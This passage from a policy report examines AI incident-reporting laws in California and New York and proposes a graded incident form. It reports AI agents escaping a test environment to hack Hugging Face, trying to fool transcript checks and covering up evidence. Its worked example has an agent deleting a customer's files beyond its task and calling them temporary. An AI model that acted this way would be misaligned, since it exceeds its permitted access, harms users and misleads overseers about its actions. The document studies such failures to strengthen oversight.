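Experience with other reporting laws suggests that companies take advantage of unclear definitions. According to Wei and Heim, when a regulator did not specify which documents about safety defects it wanted, American carmakers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and answered questions in confusing language. One manufacturer later recalled its vehicles for the defects the regulator had identified.

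Data breach laws provide better evidence, because researchers could compare American states. Where companies had to report breaches to the state's attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 per cent on average, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had taken the key. States that required reports in such cases had about 13 per cent fewer complaints about data breaches.

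The drop in complaints is a good sign that reporting duties can change companies' conduct as well as their paperwork. It is also a reason for concern about the AI laws, because a company that wants to stay silent about a deceptive model can dispute any one of several conditions for reporting.

### Review without a verdict

In both California and New York, officials must review the reports that companies send them. However, neither law tells the officials to compare a report with the company's logs, grade it, or send the company a finding. A company could describe the July attack like this:

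> Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an internal test left their test environment and broke into another company's servers. We have stopped the test.

This would probably be enough if it came with the date, a reason why the incident qualifies and a note that it involved internal use. Companies may file an amended report when they learn more, but they don't have to. Nearly everything in OpenAI's technical report goes beyond what the state laws require.

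Arnold and Llerena list questions that an incident report should answer, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long the company took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI answered most of these in its August report, and its answer about similar incidents was embarrassing. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that volunteers such details attracts more scrutiny than one that says nothing.

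New York may eventually require fuller accounts. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happens after a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving regulators this kind of power, along with the power to investigate.

The laws prohibit a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, but exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. This exemption sensibly separates false accounts from mistaken ones. But nobody can punish a false statement until someone notices it, and a reviewer who has only the company's paragraph has little chance of noticing.

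An early draft of California's law would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's versions. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The auditors would have checked whether a company had followed its own safety rules, not whether its incident reports were accurate.

#### Who can read the reports

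California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. In California, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. In New York, the office that receives the reports may share them with other government bodies.

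The public will get yearly summaries at most. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* sets 1 January 2027 as the due date for California's first. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires New York's summaries to begin in 2028, combine the incidents and leave out names. If only one or two companies report anything in a year, officials will struggle to say much without revealing which company they mean.

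Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most government records, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone else's agent, or a human attacker, do the same. But secrecy also prevents other AI companies from learning about a fault that their own systems may share. The nuclear industry handles a similar problem by publishing most event reports and withholding security details.

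#### What silence costs

In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the first penalty is always less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

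Under Levitt and Snyder's model, the New York law gives companies only a weak reason to report trouble. The penalty for not reporting is small, and a report might reveal that the company broke its own published safety rules, a violation with the same maximum penalty. Fear of bad press or of losing customers could easily outweigh either penalty.

### Public collections of AI incidents

Several groups collect reports of AI failures without relying on a legal duty to report. The AI Incident Database filters submissions from the public and publishes the results. It includes near misses, since it covers "an alleged harm or near harm event". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s monitor searches the media for reports and classifies them. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm.

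The collections mainly sort incidents by cause and by type of harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's scheme for causes covers whether a person or an AI system caused the event, whether they did so intentionally, and when it happened. Its scheme for harms has seven broad areas and 24 narrower ones.

The attack on Hugging Face would be hard to classify even with these simple labels. The agents meant to break in, but OpenAI did not mean them to, so whether the attack was "intentional" depends on whose intention counts. The AI Incident Database allows for reasonable people classifying the same event differently, and it hosts several schemes side by side. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database. One scheme for technical causes marks each label as "known" or "potential" so that readers can see which ones are guesses, and this feature would suit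 a grader well.

Severity is even less settled. The companies that develop and operate AI systems do most of the monitoring, and they assign severity levels when they sort their software's alerts. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard system for this, so an incident that one company treats as urgent may be routine at another. Someone who later classifies the event from a newspaper story has still less information to work from.

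News stories are a poor substitute for a participant's account because journalists usually know only what somebody has chosen to disclose. Anyone who recorded the Hugging Face attack between 16 and 20 July would have listed the attacker as unknown. Even after OpenAI came forward, some coverage misjudged what the agents thought they were doing. A database entry can be corrected only if a better account appears, which often won't happen for less famous incidents.

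Many incidents never reach the press. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent to the manufacturer, and 10 per cent to a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, companies hold most of their accounts of what went wrong. Those accounts matter even to companies with good monitoring software. In one study of failures in generative AI cloud services, automated monitors missed 38 per cent of the incidents, which people reported instead.

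Unlike the state reporting systems, the collections are open for anyone to read, and they can record harms that no company has a legal duty to report. But Wei and Heim note that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society rather than industry, and that such databases often lack the information needed to prevent similar incidents.

### What researchers want to change

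Wei and Heim's seven dimensions are a convenient way to see what California's legislators chose and what they could have chosen instead.

| Dimension | Options | California's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Mainly to inform the government, with penalties for not complying |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments and others | Developers must report and the public may, to a state office |
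| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, and thefts of model weights that lead to injury |
| How far the danger developed | Flaw, exposed flaw, near miss or harm | Harm, and some deception that causes none |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for frontier developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential for developers |
| After the report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Official review, optional sharing and a yearly summary |

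People disagree most about the fourth row. Some researchers whom Sidhu and colleagues cite want companies to report every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look trivial one at a time can add up. That many reports could overwhelm officials, but a system that covers only serious harm misses nearly all incidents. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none.

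As a compromise, Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring short reports of any event that is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field such as hacking, or reveals a failure of safety or security. The narrow definition in the current laws would apply only to more demanding disclosures. The July attack would easily have qualified for a short report, and the takeover of OpenAI's internal system on 5 July probably would have too.

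They favor looser deadlines than New York's. They argue that a few emergencies need an immediate response, but that staff who are still containing a breach have more urgent work than writing to the government, and that many events could wait for a regular report. Where speed matters, a brief notice could come first and the details later. New York's 72-hour deadline seems reasonable for a brief notice but far too short for a reliable account, since even the outside investigators at OpenAI lacked most of the transcripts for two weeks.

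Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a form for reporting in stages. The company first describes what the system did, without explaining why, and lists suspected causes separately. It marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and a reference number links the first report to later ones. An operator in the soap factory would write on this form that the pusher moved while her arm was inside, and put "faulty stop circuit?" under suspected causes, so an engineer would know to treat it as a guess.

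The form is better than the four items that California requires. But in their principles for reporting, Sidhu and colleagues don't address whether the body that receives a report should judge it. They also leave open whether a report should explain an incident fully or just identify one that somebody ought to investigate.

They also ask when one incident ends and another begins, which can affect reporting deadlines. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in May, on 27 June, on 5 July and from 11 July onwards. If these were four incidents, OpenAI might have owed four reports, each with its own deadline. If they were one, the company could have waited until it understood the whole affair, which would have been too late for the early episodes to serve as warnings.

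### Should AI borrow aviation's protection?

NASA's system of confidential reports from pilots is the model that people most often propose for AI. It appeals because NASA has received more than two million reports, some containing information that no other source had. Fear of lawsuits also discourages people in other fields from reporting. In a survey of health care workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would deprive a later investigator of evidence.

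Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer to AI. The Federal Railroad Administration copied it, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI companies compete fiercely and already keep their training methods secret. Unions help run the airlines' own reporting programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. AI systems also cause harm in many industries, so the relevant accounts may come from hospitals, banks or schools as well as from the developer.

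These are good reasons not to expect two million reports, but the railway example mostly shows that a voluntary system fails when companies can decline to join. A law could require companies to take part and still protect the individuals who report.

Protecting individuals is also closer to what pilots have. A pilot who reports her own mistake to NASA gets some protection from a penalty, but most proposals for AI focus on the company. Arnold and Llerena, for example, would let companies submit anonymous, combined reports so that they don't suffer for finding problems. That would encourage companies to look harder for them, but officials who receive a combined report can't ask a particular company what happened next.

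A California law already protects some employees of AI companies from retaliation if they tell the authorities about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let them raise such concerns anonymously inside the company. This protects an employee who accuses the company, but it isn't designed for one who wants to describe her own mistake. If OpenAI's on-call staff explained why they advised on 27 June that the test could continue, their account would be more useful to another AI company than anything on California's form. But they would have good reason to withhold it if they could lose their jobs for giving it.

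## A paired report for AI failures: authors, graders, scale and access

The nine systems answer the five design questions in very different ways.

| System | Author | Grader | Scale | Who can read it | Purpose of the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine patrols | Captain | Senior officers | Successful or not, with written comments | Chain of command, sometimes other captains | Awards, commands and tactics |
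| Bombing raids | Bomber crew | Intelligence officer and staff | Attacked the target or not | Air force and government | Planning |
| After-action reviews | Soldiers, in discussion | None | None | Mainly the unit | No grade; the review is for training |
| Near-collisions in Britain | Pilots and controllers | Board of volunteer experts | Risk of collision, A to E | Public, without names | Learning |
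| American nuclear plants | Operating company | Regulator | Colours, and the probability of core damage | Public, except security details | Inspections and learning |
| NCEPOD's hospital studies | Consultant | Outside clinicians | Five grades of care | Public totals | Learning |
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Outside researchers, who gave no grade | None | Public, with cuts | No grade; the reports explain the event |
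| OpenAI's confessions | AI model | Another AI model | Accuracy | Developer | Training the model |
| California's law | AI developer | State officials, who give no grade | None | Officials, with yearly public summaries | No grade; the reports inform the government |

In all nine, the account comes from someone with a stake in how it reads, and the assessor depends on that person for at least some of the facts. Assessments were most reliable where there was a second record to check the account against. Butt had photographs, the UK Airprox Board often has radar or GPS tracks, and the investigators at OpenAI had a message board to compare with the transcripts. The staff who believed the bomber crews in 1940 had no such record.

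The systems differ most in what they grade. The Airprox Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grade danger, NCEPOD grades care, and the wartime navy mainly graded results. Only the bomber staff and the judge of OpenAI's confessions graded whether the account was true. The consequences for the author differ too. A captain could lose command of his submarine and a nuclear company can face extra inspections, but a pilot whose near-collision gets the most serious grade, A, stays anonymous.

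### A proposed form

The form proposed below combines parts of these systems. No company or regulator uses it, and nobody has tested it. It covers any event in which an AI system acts outside its instructions, whether or not anyone is harmed.

| Part | Who completes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accounts | Staff on duty, affected outsiders and the AI system, each separately | Within a day of discovery |
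| 2. Log check | An internal team from outside the project | Within a week |
| 3. Grades | Two graders, working separately | Within 30 days |
| 4. Reply | The people who wrote the accounts | Within two weeks of the grades |
| 5. Final entry | The two graders together | After the reply |

The timetable is too short for a full investigation of a complicated attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months, but that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. The form serves as a narrower investigation, and its grades help to decide which incidents deserve a full one.

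### Who writes the accounts

The staff who ran the system should each write their own account, because an account signed by the whole company contains only what everyone could accept. The blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack quotes almost no reasoning by the models and none by employees. Readers therefore can't learn what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June when they advised that the test could continue.

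Affected outsiders should be able to open a report as well as contribute to one. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If only a company's own staff could open a report, there would have been none during those days.

The AI system's account goes in a separate box because it is the easiest to get and, judging by Yang and colleagues' results, among the least reliable. Before anyone tells the system what went wrong, it reports what it did, changed and left undone. The graders, not the system, decide whether the conduct was acceptable.

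Every account is locked and dated before the log check begins, and its author can add corrections but not delete anything, so readers can see what the author first wrote. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says METR and Redwood's assessment "informed its own analysis". That probably made the report more accurate, but readers can't tell what OpenAI would have written without their help.

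Several of the form's boxes come from Sidhu and colleagues' template. The form also uses their definition of an incident's end date, the day the system returned to normal, because "end" could otherwise mean the day the harm stopped.

Their template has no field for the rule the system broke. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents*, a post by a specialist in checking systems against their requirements, discusses a model that put a delegated task ahead of its user's instruction and took an irreversible action. The post identifies two provisions in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, that covered the case, but OpenAI's public report on the incident never mentions the Model Spec. The proposed form therefore adds this field. If no rule covered the case, the company may need to write one.

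### Checking the accounts against the logs

The internal team checks each factual claim in the accounts against the company's records, which works only if the company has kept the right ones. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had no times for individual actions, and most were missing a small part of what the agent had done. Each action should have a number and an exact time, so that any gap is obvious.

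Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that unauthorised changes can be detected. METR wants companies to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of what they did.

Companies also delete logs, often for good privacy reasons. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them longer where an incident is more likely or could do more damage, for example when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can delete files.

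### Who gives the grades

| Grader | Knowledge | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager | Good | Poor; may have approved the project | Hours or days |
| Internal team outside the project | Good | Fair; has the same employer | Days |
| Outside evaluator | Depends on access | Better, but may depend on being invited back | One to several weeks |
| Regulator | Often limited | Good, though it may have its own record to defend | Months |

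A senior manager is a poor choice of grader because they would be judging a system they are responsible for, as the Bureau of Ordnance did with its own torpedo. Managers should still read the report and attach a comment, as the submarine commanders did, because they can pay for the repair.

For most incidents, both graders can come from an internal team outside the project, provided that neither did the log check. For serious incidents, one grader should come from outside the company. Many companies would have to create such a team. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that only about half included a dedicated framework for responding to and investigating incidents.

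Outside evaluators can work quickly when a company has already written its account. On 3 March 2026, Anthropic gave METR a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR published a review nine days later. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the information in the report separately from the rigour of its analysis, and comments on what Anthropic cut from the public version.

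METR's reviews also provide some evidence that a company will tolerate a bad mark. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, and judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR has since published an updated review beside the original, with an explanation of the differences. Anthropic kept inviting reviewers, since METR's list of publications includes reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report. These documents concern future danger, and a company might be more sensitive about an incident that has already hurt somebody.

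An invitation can still come with conditions. One commenter on a LessWrong post of the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, and suggested that the law should require this for incidents above a set severity. In the long term, such a law is better than relying on goodwill. A regulator could choose the outside grader and guarantee access without grading anything itself.

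### What the grades measure

The form has separate grades for accuracy, severity and conduct instead of an overall mark. Each scale has only three steps, so that graders can tell the steps apart.

| Grade | What it applies to | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Each account | Accurate, minor errors, materially wrong |
| Severity | Actual harm, and the worst plausible harm | Minor, serious, major |
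| Conduct | The AI system, and the company | Acceptable, needs improvement, poor |

An account is materially wrong if an error or omission in it would lead a reader to do the wrong thing about the incident. Omissions have to count because Smyth and colleagues found that agents often mislead readers by leaving things out.

Harm is minor if someone can undo it completely, serious if it does lasting damage to one person or organisation, and major if it kills somebody or does lasting damage to many. To find the worst plausible harm, the graders ask what remained to prevent a worse outcome, as European aviation authorities do. Graders can also answer "cannot tell" rather than guess, as the Airprox Board's grade D allows.

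To avoid the outcome bias that Caplan and colleagues found, the graders assess conduct before they learn the outcome. Someone who isn't grading prepares a copy of the file that ends just after the decision under review and removes anything in it that reveals the outcome. The graders record their conduct grades, then read the rest. The full file stays available so that auditors can check what was removed. This method won't work for an incident that has already been in the newspapers.

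### Who sees what

| Reader | Accounts | Grades | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team involved | All | Both graders' marks and reasons | All |
| The rest of the company | All, without names | Both graders' marks and reasons | On request |
| Other developers | A description of the fault and the repair | Severity | None |
| Regulators | All, without names | Both graders' marks and reasons | On demand |
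| The public | A short summary | Final grades | None |

The team sees the reasons for its grades so that it can respond to them, as a nuclear company can. Affected outsiders see the final entry and any finding about their account.

Colleagues need to hear about an incident quickly, because it can leave behind something that a later agent can use. Axios reports that in a separate test at OpenAI, another internal model found signing-key material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential.

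The company may hold back details that would help someone repeat an attack, but it must set a date to reconsider. It may also remove trade secrets from the version that other developers and the public see. The outside grader reads the uncut version and states whether the cuts hide anything important to the conclusions, as METR's reviewers have done.

Sensitive logs should stay on the company's computers, where graders can read them under supervision, because attackers also target outside evaluators. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

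### An agent that deletes a customer's files

In an invented example, a wedding photographer asks an AI agent to rename the pictures in one folder on her computer. The disk fills up partway through, and the agent deletes a second folder to make room. Ezell and colleagues mention a similar real case, in which an agent with access to a user's computer changed the system until the computer no longer worked.

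When the company asks the agent for its account, it writes:

> I renamed all 1,840 photographs in the Harper folder. The disk ran out of space partway through, so I removed some temporary files and continued. I changed nothing else.

The engineer on duty writes that the agent can reach the whole drive because customers keep their pictures in many places, but that it must always ask before deleting anything. The photographer writes that she asked for some renaming and woke up to find four finished wedding albums gone. She had made a backup the previous Sunday.

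The internal team checks these claims against the logs.

| Claim | Author | What the records contain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed 1,840 photographs | Agent | 1,840 successful rename commands | Correct |
| Removed temporary files | Agent | A command at 16:14 that deleted 3,112 files from "old_exports" | Wrong |
| The agent always asks before deleting | Engineer | A confirmation step on the delete button, but none on typed commands | Wrong |
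| Four albums gone | Photographer | Five album folders in "old_exports" | Minor error |

The log also shows that the agent listed the folder's contents a minute before deleting it, and many of the files had "FINAL" in their names. The agent could therefore have known that the files weren't temporary when it called them that. The engineer did not know about the typed commands, so his account was mistaken rather than knowingly false.

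A colleague cuts the file at 16:14 and removes the photographer's account, which would give away the result. The remaining file includes a support message from three weeks earlier, in which another customer said the agent had "tidied up" a folder without asking. That customer got the folder back, and the support staff closed the case.

One grader comes from the internal team and the other from outside the company.

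| | Internal grader | Outside grader | Final entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: agent | Materially wrong | Materially wrong | Materially wrong |
| Accuracy: engineer | Minor errors | Materially wrong | Materially wrong |
| Accuracy: photographer | Minor errors | Minor errors | Minor errors |
| Actual harm | Minor | Serious | Serious |
| Worst plausible harm | Serious | Major | Major |
| Conduct: agent | Poor | Poor | Poor |
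| Conduct: company | Acceptable | Poor | Acceptable / poor |

The definitions settle most of the disagreements. The internal grader had treated the engineer's mistake as a detail, but anyone who believed him would have left every other customer exposed. The grader had also called the harm minor because the photographer recovered 2,900 of the 3,112 files from her backup. The other 212 are permanently lost, and wedding photographs can't be retaken. The potential harm extended to the hundreds of other customers the same agent worked for, including dental surgeries with patients' records.

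The two graders still disagree about the company's conduct. The internal grader thinks one vague message was not enough to reveal the fault, while the outside grader thinks any report of an agent deleting something without permission should have gone to an engineer that day. Both views are reasonable, so the entry keeps both marks. A forced compromise would hide the most useful question the incident raises, which is what support staff should do with such messages.

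The final entry reads:

> While renaming photographs, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted 3,112 files from another folder. The customer permanently lost 212 of them. The agent broke the rule that it must ask before deleting anything outside its task, and then described the files as temporary. The confirmation step did not cover typed commands. The agent had access to the whole drive and took the folder's name as proof that nobody needed it. The company has extended the confirmation step to typed commands and limited the agent to folders that the customer selects.

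This entry sorts the causes into Ezell and colleagues' three groups. The confirmation step was a fault in the system, the access to the whole drive was part of the context, and the conclusion about the folder was a cognitive error. They use that last term for a visible flaw in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks as people do.

Both graders marked the agent's conduct as poor before they learned about the backup, so their grades did not depend on how much she recovered.

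### Auditing the reports

The graders will make mistakes too. Once a year, people who took no part in the original grading should draw some finished reports at random, examine the full logs and decide whether each final entry was materially wrong. Suppose that they check 30 reports and find 6 that were:

6 / 30 = 20%

The true rate among all the year's reports could be quite different. A standard formula for a 95 per cent interval, with p for the share found, n for the number checked and z = 1.96, is:

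(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

(0.2640 ± 0.1568) / 1.1281 ≈ 0.10 to 0.37

So the audit is consistent with an error rate from about 10 to 37 per cent. A company might accept the lower rate, but at the higher one it should stop relying on its grades. Checking four times as many reports, 120, and finding 24 errors would roughly halve the range, to between 14 and 28 per cent.

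The 30 reports must come from a random draw, since managers could choose ones that they expect to pass.

This audit can't find incidents that nobody reported. To find those, the auditors could check a random sample of agents' sessions, much as Wijk and colleagues traced random messages to find missing transcripts. If 300 sessions contained no unreported incident, the auditors could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all sessions contained one. For a company that runs a million sessions a year, that could still mean nearly 10,000 incidents. It would be more efficient to concentrate on riskier sessions, such as those in which an agent deleted something.

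### Objections to the form

Company lawyers will object that a written grade of "poor" would help anyone who wants to sue. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability already discourages companies from documenting incidents. The best solution is a law like Britain's Article 16 for aviation reports, with similar exceptions for serious misconduct. It could keep the accounts and conduct grades out of court but leave the logs available, so that the photographer could still prove what happened to her albums. A company can't create this protection for itself, and until a legislature does, lawyers will probably soften the conduct grades or advise against writing them down.

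Workload is a more practical worry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's account of that attack at 37 pages and the outside one at 91. Few incidents need anything like this. Suppose that a company has 1,000 reports a year, that a log check takes two hours, and that two graders spend 16 hours each on the 50 most serious cases and half an hour each on the rest. Auditing 30 reports takes another 16 hours apiece:

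2,000 + 1,600 + 950 + 480 = 5,030 hours

That is about three full-time employees. The figures are invented, and a company with poor logs would need far more time. A large developer, though, could afford several times as many people.

People and AI systems may also learn to game the form. A team can describe a serious incident as trivial, so someone outside the team has to set the severity. If a developer trains a model on the accuracy grades its accounts receive, the developer should score each account separately from the work, as OpenAI does with confessions.

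AI systems may be harder to deal with than people in this respect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked hard to fool a check they expected on their transcripts. An agent that can read the instructions for the log check could do the same, so the company should keep those instructions out of its reach. Random audits help because an author can't know which reports the auditors will choose.

The hardest objection to answer is the shortage of qualified graders. An outside grader needs to understand how agents work, be able to read long technical logs and have no stake in the company, and most people who meet the first two requirements work for AI developers. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to investigate incidents rigorously. Money is a smaller problem, at least for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate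 incidents.

Companies could lend staff to grade one another's incidents, as nuclear plants do through INPO, although AI developers compete much more directly and would want strict limits on what visitors see. Software can establish which files an agent touched, leaving human graders less to read. Even so, outsiders will probably grade only a small share of serious incidents for the next few years. The other reports are still worth writing and storing with their logs, because a grader can review them later as long as the company hasn't deleted the logs.
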